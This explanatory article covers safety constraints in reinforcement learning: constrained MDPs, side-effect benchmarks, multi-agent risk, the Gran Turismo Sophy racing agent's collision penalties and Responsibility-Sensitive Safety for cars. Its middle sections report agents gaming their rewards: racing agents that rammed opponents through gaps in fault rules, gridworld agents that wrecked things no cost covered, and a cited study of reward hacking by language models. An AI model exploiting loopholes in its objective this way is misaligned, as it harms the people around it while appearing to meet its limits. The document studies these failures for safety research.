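# Safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents that share an environment with human players and other agents

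## Safety constraints when the agent is alone, and what other players change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes an environment, such as a game, a simulated road or a warehouse floor, and chooses an action. After each step it receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish). In most current work the policy is a neural network. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games and video games, and also to robots, power grids, drug dosing and cars, where a bad action can break equipment or hurt someone.

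Safety constraints are limits on harmful behaviour that a designer imposes alongside the reward. For an agent that acts alone, the basic theory of these limits dates from the 1990s and is fairly well developed. Less of it applies when people or other agents share the environment. Whether an action is safe then depends partly on what the others do, and they have their own aims.

### The constrained Markov decision process

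The standard model of a lone agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

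A designer who worries about accidents could simply subtract points for each one, but the subtraction has to be the right size. If it is too small, the agent accepts accidents as the price of speed; if it is too large, the agent may stop moving. The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, keeps reward and harm apart. The environment returns a second number at each step, the cost c(s, a), and the designer fixes a budget d for it. The task is to find the policy that

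maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where the sums run over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and E is the average over all the ways an episode can go. Suppose the cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 at every other time. The expected cost is then essentially the discounted probability of failure, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out. Leaving the discount aside, a budget of 0.05 allows one failure in twenty episodes.

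Many training algorithms handle the budget by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − λc. After each round, the algorithm changes the weight λ in proportion to the gap between the measured cost and the budget. λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, down to a minimum of zero. If λ ends at zero, the constraint has no influence on the finished policy.

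Even for a lone agent, the guarantee holds only on average, so individual episodes can still go badly. It also applies only to the policy at the end of training, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that simple penalty-based methods can exceed the budget during training. Constrained policy optimisation (2017) restricts each update so that the cost stays close to the budget throughout. Where a single violation is unacceptable, designers require a limit to hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between cars, and often enforce it with a separate component that overrides unsafe actions.

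### Harm that nobody wrote down

A cost function includes only the harms its designer thought of, so an agent can stay within every budget and still wreck something that no budget covers. Researchers call changes that the task did not require "side effects", and they began to build test environments for them in the late 2010s.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced an early set of environments. Each is a board of at most ten by ten cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for every step. It observes this reward but never sees a second score, the performance function, which measures how well it does what the designers actually want.

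In the side-effects task, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a path two steps longer and push it sideways, which is reversible. The hidden score deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the short path earns a reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the longer path earns 43 on both. A reward-maximising agent therefore takes the short path and leaves the box in the corner.

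Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high reward but ignored whether they could move the box back. The team had expected this, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for detecting irreversible moves. Adding the corner penalty to the reward would fix the task, but it would teach the agent only about boxes in corners. The team wanted methods that would also prevent side effects no one had listed, such as a broken vase or a scratched table.

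Several proposals penalise the agent for its effect on the world in general. Relative reachability, the subject of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), penalises the agent for making states harder to reach. The reachability of a state is the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to get there, so it is close to 1 for a nearby state and 0 for one the agent can no longer reach. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and chooses a weight λ. The penalty is λ times the average absolute change in how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could still earn, compared with doing nothing for a step.

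The Gridworlds contain only a few things to break, and the damage appears at once. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The agent moves around the grid, adding and removing live cells. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked area and one for each unwanted red cell it removes. It earns nothing for the green patterns elsewhere on the board, but they are fragile, and one careless step can set off a spreading collapse.

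To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run without the agent and sampled 1,000 later states. They then did the same from the board the agent left behind. The score measures how much the green cells differ between the two samples, as a share of the maximum possible damage. Without any penalty, an agent building patterns on an otherwise still board achieved 48 per cent of the possible performance, with a side-effect score of 0.35. They then penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. A penalty of 1 per cell reduced the side-effect score to 0.21 and performance to 42 per cent. A penalty of 2 reduced them to 0.13 and 27 per cent, and most episodes ran close to the limit of 1,000 steps.

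The same penalty did worse on boards with spawners, cells that keep producing new life at random. Every new cell counted as a departure from the starting state, whatever had caused it, so the agent had an incentive to suppress the spawners' output. In one removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disruption of these random patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. Spawners are the closest thing in SafeLife to another actor, since they change the board independently of the agent. If a person moved the chairs in a room, this penalty would count those changes as departures in much the same way.

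Attainable utility preservation did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary reward that a small network had derived from random exploration. On boards with spawners, the agent earned 111 per cent of an unpenalised agent's reward and caused 39 per cent of its side effects. On an easy removal task it cut side effects by only a quarter, and raising the penalty weight λ far enough made the agent stop moving altogether. The paper tested agents on the boards used in training, so the results are little evidence of how they would do on unfamiliar ones. The method also takes no account of other agents. It protects the agent's own ability to pursue various goals, which may not preserve what another player can do.

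Researchers still use the Gridworlds to test agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them to text for language models and did not tell the models the goal. In the box task, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 41.2 points of reward and 34.8 on the hidden score. Gallego described the board and the goal to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and let them reflect on their attempts between rounds. When they had only the reward to reflect on, both ended at a median hidden score of 35. When they also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, both found the detour and reached 43. Gallego formulates the aim as maximising reward with zero expected warnings, which is a constrained decision process with a budget of zero. This method still needs a person or a system to recognise the danger and send the warning.

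Both benchmarks also remain single-player, and Kushwaha and colleagues list them that way in their 2026 table of environments. Leike and colleagues left out multi-agent problems because these were harder to specify as gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, including in its dealings with other agents, and they considered this beyond their scope. The closest thing to a second player in the Gridworlds is an unseen friend or foe in a room with two boxes, who guesses which box the agent will open and places the reward accordingly. The agent has no way to harm the foe, though the foe can deprive it of the reward.

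### What other players change

The model for several agents is the Markov game. In each step, every agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and together these actions form the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N). The next state follows from P(s′ | s, a), and agent i receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a), which may depend on every agent's action. Adding costs and budgets for the agents gives a constrained Markov game, the usual model for teams of robots. A human can be one of the players, although no one has specified the human's reward.

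Suppose for a moment that everyone except agent 1 follows a fixed policy. Agent 1 then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities that average over what the others do:

P̄(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₋₁(a₋₁ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₋₁).

Here a₋₁ stands for the actions of all the other players, π₋₁ for the policies that produce them, and the sum runs over every combination of actions they might choose. All the single-agent methods apply to this process, but the agent's expected cost now depends on the other players' policies, which are part of its environment. If different people take their places, the same agent policy has a different expected cost, and the earlier proof that it stays within budget no longer applies.

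A policy that satisfies its safety constraint with one partner can far exceed the limit with another. Suppose a robot passes through a doorway once per episode, with a budget of 0.05 expected collisions per episode. Its policy is to drive straight through, so it collides whenever someone else enters at the same moment. In training, a scripted partner does so in 2 per cent of episodes, which gives 0.02 expected collisions per episode, and the constraint holds. The robot then goes to work in a building where a human enters at the same moment in 20 per cent of episodes. The same policy now produces 0.20 expected collisions per episode, four times the budget.

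More testing with the scripted partner would not have helped. Ten thousand episodes would have produced about 200 collisions and a very precise estimate of the collision rate with that partner, but not with the human. Training also gave the robot no reason to be cautious. When the collision rate is below budget, the penalty weight λ falls to zero, and waiting at the door only loses time. To meet the budget with the human, the robot would have to wait in at least three out of four episodes, assuming that waiting always prevents the collision (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05).

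Other players change the doorway problem in two ways. First, the risk of an action depends on what others do in the same step. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that many constraints, including collision avoidance, concern the agents' joint configuration and do not split into a separate cost for each agent. If the others are reckless, an agent may be able to stay safe only by giving up a great deal of reward. Second, people may behave differently from the agent's training partners. Developers often train an agent alongside copies of itself, a method called self-play, but these copies share its habits at a door, so they prepare it poorly for strangers.

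The players' interests may also conflict. Suppose the robot and the human both try to go through first. If the robot always goes first and people learn to stand back, collisions may become rare and the robot will stay within its budget, even though the humans do all the waiting. A cost function that counts only collisions doesn't measure that waiting time. In a competitive setting there may not be a single objective to maximise, since an improvement for one player can be a loss for another.

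The cost in the example also ignores fault, since it is 1 per collision whether the robot hit the human or the human walked into a stationary robot. Penalising the robot for every contact gives it a reason to avoid the door whenever people are nearby, but without any penalty it has no reason to brake. Designers therefore need a rule for dividing responsibility, especially in racing and driving. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the idea of penalising each agent for the extra risk its own behaviour adds, though they regard a general solution as an open problem.

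Other players may learn, too. People who discover that the robot always waits may stop looking before they enter, which could raise the 20 per cent to 40. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing, but most proofs that a training algorithm will settle on a good policy assume a fixed environment.

Finally, other players may be hostile. Someone who wants the robot to fail can step into the doorway every time it approaches. The policy's cost then rises from 0.02 in training to 1.00, twenty times the budget. A constraint on average behaviour towards ordinary visitors does not protect against this.

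Each case below isolates one or two of these changes. The first is a racing game in which the other drivers are human and a collision may be either side's fault.

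## Gran Turismo Sophy: fair racing against human drivers

Gran Turismo Sport is a PlayStation 4 racing simulation realistic enough that the FIA, the governing body of world motor sport, has sanctioned it. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI, a research company within Sony, trained a reinforcement learning agent called Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, to race in the game against four of the world's best players. Within a day or two of training, the agent was faster on an empty track than 95 per cent of the human players in a reference set. Driving close to other people was harder. In Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy*, the project's leader, Peter Wurman, said the team had underestimated how difficult it would be to make the agent neither too aggressive nor too timid.

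Racing etiquette is partly a matter of judgement. Cars often touch lightly by accident, and the rules tolerate this. After heavier contact, human judges called stewards review the incident and decide which driver, if any, to penalise. They consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars just afterwards. A penalised car must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until it has served its penalty. But when GT Sophy touched another car, the game sent it only a contact flag, which didn't indicate who had caused the contact or whether a steward would object.

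One of the paper's referees doubted that etiquette deserved so much space, since it seemed to only mean forbidding certain collisions. The team replied in Nature's *Peer Review File* that racing allows some collisions, and that the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones is imprecise and depends on context. Earlier milestones such as chess and Go had not involved human judges.

### Rewards for progress and passing

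Ten times a second, GT Sophy chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for the throttle or brake. Its inputs are the state of its own car, a map of roughly the next six seconds of track, and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars. Its main reward is the distance in metres it has advanced along the centre line since the previous step. It loses points for leaving the course or hitting walls.

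With only these rewards, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash. The team therefore added a reward for passing. Let Lᵢ be the distance along the track from the agent to opponent i, positive when the opponent is ahead, and let L′ᵢ be the same distance one step later. The passing reward is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − L′ᵢ),

where the sum includes only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. An agent that closes a gap from 30 metres to 28 earns 2 points before weighting, and loses them if the gap opens again. Because gains and losses cancel, it can't collect points by passing the same car over and over. But the reward also gives it a reason to push past a car that is in the way, so the penalties for contact have to work against it.

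Wurman and colleagues combined all the rewards and penalties into one weighted sum and tuned the weights by hand for each track. They did not use a constrained decision process with a limit on collisions.

### From pulling over to ramming

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the penalty designs in the order the team tried them. The first penalised the agent for every collision, whoever had caused it. In tests against strong drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking around opponents and giving way when they approached. Because it was penalised even for collisions that stewards would have blamed on the other driver, it had learned to avoid anyone who might hit it. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over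 to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

That agent would meet almost any limit on contact, but it no longer raced competitively. Sony AI also worried that opponents would learn that the agent always yields and steer towards it to get past. This would reverse the roles in the doorway example, with the agent doing all the waiting.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent had caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which car was to blame for a collision, but they had too few labelled examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, but under each one the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised.

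Just over a week before the first public race, in July 2021, the newest agents drove against Polyphony Digital's best racers. They crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when others tried to pass. The testers said the stewards would disqualify them from the real event. Wurman and colleagues report more generally that, as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

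A more accurate rule for assigning blame in collisions could produce worse driving, because training changes which collisions happen. Suppose a rule always blames the car behind when one car runs into the back of another. This is usually right, but an agent in front can brake unexpectedly early in a corner, let the follower hit it and receive no penalty. If the follower spins off, the agent gains a place. A steward would notice the early braking, but the rule depends only on which car was behind. A rule can therefore agree with the stewards on nearly every collision between ordinary drivers and still fail in training, which pushes the agent towards the few cases the rule gets wrong if those cases gain it places.

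### The final penalties

In the week that remained, the team switched to a small penalty for any collision plus larger ones for especially bad collisions. The paper's Methods give three terms:

any-collision penalty: −maxᵢ cᵢ

rear-end penalty: −Σᵢ cᵢ fᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖²

unsporting-collision penalty: −maxᵢ uᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in contact with car i and 0 otherwise, fᵢ is 1 if car i is ahead of the agent and 0 otherwise, and v and vᵢ are the velocities of the agent and car i. The any-collision penalty is the same for a scrape and a crash. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the relative speed, so a bump at five times the relative speed is penalized twenty-five times as much.

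The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the cars exceed 300 km/h. Raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent very timid. In the unsporting-collision penalty, uᵢ is 1 if the agent runs into the back or side of another car on a straight. It is also 1 for any collision in a curve, unless the other car ran into the back of the agent.

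| Collision | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hits the car ahead on a straight | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent sideswipes a car slightly behind it on a straight | yes | no | yes |
| In a curve, a car slightly behind turns into the agent's side | yes | no | yes |
| Another car runs into the back of the agent | yes | no | no |

These penalty terms still use a rough rule to assign fault. In a curve, the agent receives the unsporting penalty even if the other driver turned into its side. The any-collision penalty covers collisions that this rule misses. For example, an agent that brakes early to make a following car hit it is now penalized, though much less than for ramming another car.

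How well a contact penalty works depends on its weight relative to the rest of the reward. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward weights for a later agent with a closely related reward, though they are not the 2022 agent's weights. The later agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and 3 points per metre gained on a nearby opponent. It loses 6 points for car contact, plus 0.5 times the squared difference in speed. A complete pass, from 40 metres behind a car to 20 metres in front of it, therefore earns 180 points for the 60 metres gained. If the 6-point penalty applies at every step, that equals the penalty for 30 steps, or three seconds, of contact at equal speeds. Ignoring the discount factor, the agent would still gain reward overall from a pass that required two seconds of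 such contact, if it had no other way past.

The penalties thus reduced the agent's reward for contact but set no limit on contact that an algorithm could enforce, so people adjusted the penalty weights after watching races and listening to test drivers.

The final reward again penalised the agent for collisions that others had caused, yet the agent no longer kept away from other cars. Sony AI attributes this to better practice opponents and to the agent's greater skill at driving close to other cars, which made being near them less risky. Larger networks, better training algorithms and a better way of representing opponents all helped. An early representation measured distances along virtual rays from the car, which left blind spots and did not directly give an opponent's speed. A grid around the car was better, but a second car in the same cell was invisible, and the network's output could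 jump when an opponent crossed a cell boundary. The final version listed up to seven cars ahead and seven behind, in order of distance, with their movements. Whether the same penalty makes an agent timid can therefore depend on how well the agent avoids collisions at close range.

### Practice against copies and against others

Self-play had worked well for Go and other games, but it was not enough for Gran Turismo. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a human braking into a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. Suppose both cars brake at 15 metres per second squared, and the human in front starts 0.2 seconds before the agent behind. The human's car is then 3 metres per second slower, so the gap shrinks by 3 metres every second until the agent brakes harder or hits the car. An agent that has only raced copies of itself has had little reason to leave room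 for this. Even a small bump at that moment can make the human lose control, and the stewards will penalise the agent.

A driver can be penalized because of another driver's mistake, whereas in chess or Go an opponent's mistake can only help. Micah Carroll and colleagues had found a related problem in 2019, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves but considerably worse with human partners, so a high score with a copy was a misleading sign of how an agent would do with a person. Agents trained with a model of recorded human play did better with people.

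Sony AI trained GT Sophy against agents from earlier experiments, picked because they behaved reasonably well, and against the game's slower built-in drivers. It did not use models of human drivers. The agent practised alone and with one, two, three or seven opponents nearby, from varied positions and at varied speeds.

Some situations were still too rare, such as the slingshot pass, in which a car follows closely behind another on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. This might happen a few times in a race or not at all, and it depends on where the car in front drives. If that car always keeps to the right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. The team asked a retired competitive player to identify the critical situations on each track, then set these up repeatedly, using simple controllers to keep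 the opponents on chosen paths. For Sarthe, they also recorded the moments just before the agent lost control of its car and used them as starting points for more practice.

### What happens without each part

The team tested the penalties and the opponents separately by training agents with parts removed. Each agent then drove seven-lap races at Sarthe, in teams of four, against copies of the version of GT Sophy that raced in October 2021. The team recorded the score (19.5 points was a tie) and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of contact that stewards might penalise.

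In the penalty experiment, the agents became notably more aggressive as the team removed collision terms from the reward. One variant dropped the any-collision penalty but kept the more selective terms, making it similar to the earlier designs that penalised only collisions that were the agent's fault. Another dropped all collision penalties. Test drivers and stewards judged both much too unsportsmanlike. The selective terms alone were not enough, which supports Sony AI's explanation that the any-collision penalty closed the loopholes.

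For the opponent experiment, the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations of opponents, without changing the reward. Agents that had practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and had middling scores. According to Sony AI, the built-in drivers behaved too much alike for the agents to learn how to handle other opponents. Agents that had practised against accident-prone opponents learned to expect a collision whenever another car was close, so they kept their distance and lost. Agents trained against the mixed population had the best scores and caused the fewest collisions.

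The choice of practice opponents alone could therefore make the agent reckless or timid, even with every penalty unchanged, and a designer could not predict which from just the reward function. The experiments are limited because all the test opponents were copies of GT Sophy, so they measure only how the agents behave around a skilled machine. The evidence about people comes from the test drivers and two public events.

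### The races of July and October 2021

In both events, four GT Sophy cars raced four human drivers on three tracks, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The humans were Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu, all leading Japanese players.

On 2 July the humans won by 86 points to 70. Over the whole event, the stewards gave the GT Sophy team two collision penalties and one warning, and gave the humans one collision penalty. In their reply to the referees, the developers described the July agent as timid around other cars. Once, at Sarthe, it slowed down and moved over to let Yamanaka pass. It also started badly and struggled to catch cars that were 50 to 70 metres ahead. An agent can therefore be too timid and still receive more collision penalties than its human opponents, because giving way on a straight does little to prevent it from misjudging a later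 corner.

The team then had 111 days to improve the agent. They enlarged the network, changed the training scenarios, made small changes to the reward and improved the population of opponents.

Training produced thousands of policies whose skills fluctuated from one to the next, so choosing one to race took considerable work. The team filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the course, and ran the best through a set of skill tests. A committee then reviewed the numbers and videos, held a tournament among the candidates and raced the finalists against test drivers. Human judgement of sportsmanship therefore shaped both the penalties and the choice of policy.

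On 21 October GT Sophy won the rematch by 104 points to 52 and took the first two places in every race. The race at Sarthe had the most incidents. The GT Sophy team received two penalties there for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

The start at Sarthe had been a problem throughout development. All eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. Eight GT Sophy cars might get through fairly smoothly, but with human drivers the start was always chaotic and the cars bumped each other. The team therefore used a separate policy, chosen for how well it handled starts, for the first 2,100 metres. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the chicane, slid off the course and fell to last place, though it went on to win the race.

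The agent also took risks for little gain. The developers told the referees that it sometimes tried to pass in the final chicane at Sarthe and received a penalty, although it could have passed more easily later. They had tried hard to discourage this, partly by switching off the passing reward there. One referee, J. Christian Gerdes, who works on automated race cars, had suggested that the passing reward covered too short a time for the agent to learn patience. With the discount factor the team used, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

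GT Sophy's victory shows that a competitive agent can stay within the stewards' tolerance. It is weak evidence that the agent was as safe as the human drivers, because the published counts do not show it receiving fewer contact penalties than they did in either event. The counts are also very small. If penalties occur independently and at a steady rate, two in one race are consistent with a long-run average of 0.2 to 7.2 per race at the 95 per cent confidence level, and one is consistent with 0.03 to 5.6. The team told the referees that a single race is not statistically significant, and based its confidence in the October agent on internal tests.

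GT Sophy's speed further complicates the comparison. Gerdes pointed out that a car with a large advantage in lap time needs little skill at passing, because it stays in front once it gets there. It also spends less time near other cars, so it has fewer chances to hit them. A fairer measure would be penalties per minute spent close to another car.

### Later agents and automated penalties

The game gave GT Sophy exact positions, which a real car would have to estimate. Lee and colleagues trained an agent for the successor game, Gran Turismo 7, that drives from a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and measurements of its own motion. In races against nineteen of the game's built-in drivers, it started last and consistently won.

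The researchers measured sportsmanship by collision time, the total time the agent's car was touching another. From each training run, they chose the saved version that won by the largest margin among those with a shorter collision time than the longest they had recorded for a human champion, Mikail Hizal. This resembles a constrained decision process, but the researchers applied the limit when selecting the agent, not during training. The limit also depended on very little human data. Hizal drove three trials on each track, and a trial restarted under the protocol if the player spun out.

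At Sarthe, the chosen agent still had a higher collision time than Hizal when tested over 500 races. The researchers attributed this to randomness in the game, since most collisions happen at the first corner and small differences there change the rest of the race. The selection method may also have contributed, because the version that scores best on a noisy measurement has often been lucky and tends to do worse in later tests. Collision time also ignores fault and force, so a long, gentle scrape counts for more than a short hit that sends someone off the track. All the opponents were built-in drivers, so the races didn't test how the agent behaves toward people.

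Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace the years of manual work on the reward. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a description of the data available from the game and a one-sentence goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". GPT-4o wrote the code for several reward functions, and the team trained an agent with each of the more promising ones. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared videos and data from the agents in pairs and picked the best agent. A team member then described what was wrong with that agent, and GPT-4o revised the reward. The team ran this cycle four times.

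An agent passed if its collision time and its time off the course were each no higher than the highest value among five GT Sophy agents. With human feedback, all ten runs produced an agent that passed, and three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, only three of the ten runs produced an agent that passed. GPT-4.1 was fairly good at judging which of two agents was better, agreeing with human experts 74 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. A short comment from a person after each round therefore seems to have added something that these models' own feedback lacked, although newer models may do better.

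The passing rate is a limited measure of safety for two reasons. The evaluation ranked a hundred races by performance and kept only the middle half, so it may well have dropped the worst accidents. The researchers also took reward functions from runs that had gone badly and adjusted their weights until the scores matched those of a successful reward almost perfectly. One of the retrained agents finished higher but collided more. Two rewards can score nearly all recorded driving alike and still produce different amounts of contact, for much the same reason that the hand-written fault rules failed.

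The reward that Ma and colleagues list for their GT Sophy baseline again includes a fault rule, a complex penalty based on the squared difference in velocity that applies only if the agent is judged to have caused the collision. The developers evidently still wanted to distinguish between causing a crash and suffering one, but they also kept a constant penalty for any collision.

### From champions to ordinary players

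GT Sophy has since been released in Gran Turismo 7, a commercial game with millions of players. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), it appeared on four circuits in February 2023 and became a permanent feature that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025, and the agent can now drive well over 500 cars. The retrospective describes tests on more than 1,000 consoles in parallel and further training in sportsmanship, but it gives no figures for contact or penalties in races with the public.

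A low collision rate in the 2021 events would be weak evidence that Sophy can race safely with other drivers. Gran Turismo lists four, six and seven laps for the three races, so each event had seventeen laps, and the same four people drove in both. They were also among the most predictable opponents the agent could have had. Champions hold a steady line, brake at nearly the same point each lap and know racing etiquette, while a beginner may brake in the middle of a straight or rejoin the track without looking.

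GT Sophy observes cars behind it as clearly as cars in front, while a human has to use the mirrors or turn the view. Wurman and colleagues note that the agent never practised against opponents with limited vision, so it did not deliberately exploit human blind spots. For the same reason, it had no practice with drivers who do not know it is there. A casual player might turn straight into a car that is trying to pass on the inside. The 2021 races would hardly have revealed this problem, because the human drivers were champions, who check their mirrors before a corner.

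The agent has also changed. Wurman told Scientific American that the team had trained a separate version of GT Sophy for each combination of car and track. The released version has to handle hundreds of cars, and Sony AI has retrained it several times. Any conclusions the stewards reached in October 2021 applied to particular policies on three tracks.

Better evidence would require far more races with the game's actual players. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent causes a serious collision in fewer than one race in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 races without one. A game with millions of players could supply that many quickly, but someone would still have to decide who was at fault in each crash. Players of different skill would need separate counts, because a low average collision rate could hide a high rate among beginners. These figures would describe ordinary play,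 not how the agent responds to players who try to make it crash.

These problems are not urgent in a game, because a player who gets pushed off the track can start another race. But Wurman and colleagues suggest that similar techniques may soon be useful for drones, robots that work with people and self-driving cars. Gerdes objected that controlling a real vehicle is a big step from playing a video game. The method also relied on people to watch the agent crash, judge whether it was to blame and adjust the penalties until they were satisfied. On a public road, much of that judgement has to come before the crash, so some engineers have tried to write formal rules of fault.

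## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: driving among people who may cause a crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules that define what a driver must do to avoid being at fault for a crash. Three researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in 2017. The rules limit what a self-driving car may do at each moment but not how it chooses among the allowed actions, so a developer can combine RSS with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

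Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) first rule out a stronger guarantee in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They give the example of a car on a motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. None of its actions is absolutely safe, because any of the other cars could hit it whatever it does. Forbidding such positions would force the car to stay parked, because they arise on every busy motorway.

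Since no car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires instead that it never cause one, and that it be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. In the doorway example, a robot met its collision budget with one partner and exceeded it with another. RSS avoids this difficulty because a car can follow its rules whether other drivers are careful or reckless. However, the rules limit only how many crashes the car causes, not how many it is in.

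The researchers also wanted rules that an engineer could check in advance, because road testing would take too long. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any software change would mean starting again. Even a million hours without a fatal accident would be weak evidence that a car is as safe as human drivers, since a car twice as dangerous would have a 14 per cent chance of the same result.

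Simulated driving is much faster than road testing, but "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose a simulator reproduces the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. A new policy might, once in a hundred million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers. The match on the first policy would not show whether the simulated drivers react to that action as people do.

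### The safe following distance

Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. This is the duty of care. A driver who prepared for the worst that everyone else could do would never move, so drivers make assumptions about what others may reasonably do. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers, and it formalises five rules:

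1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, suppose the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The driver behind takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes at some minimum rate until the car stops. The following distance is safe if the two cars still do not touch. The smallest such distance is

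d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- vᵣ and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the response time of the rear car
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b, the least braking the rear car must apply afterwards
- B, the hardest braking that the rear driver has to expect from the front car.

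Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The follower takes 1 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the follower covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before it brakes and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 m to stop, while the leader stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or 2.8 s of travel at 20 m/s.

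If the response time is 0.1 s and both cars brake at 8 m/s², the same formula gives 2.01 + 25.50 − 25, or about 2.5 m. The faster response alone reduces the distance to 28 m, and equal braking alone reduces it to about 26 m. The 2.5 m figure depends on knowing accurately how hard both cars can brake. If the leader braked at 9 m/s², the follower would need 5.3 m.

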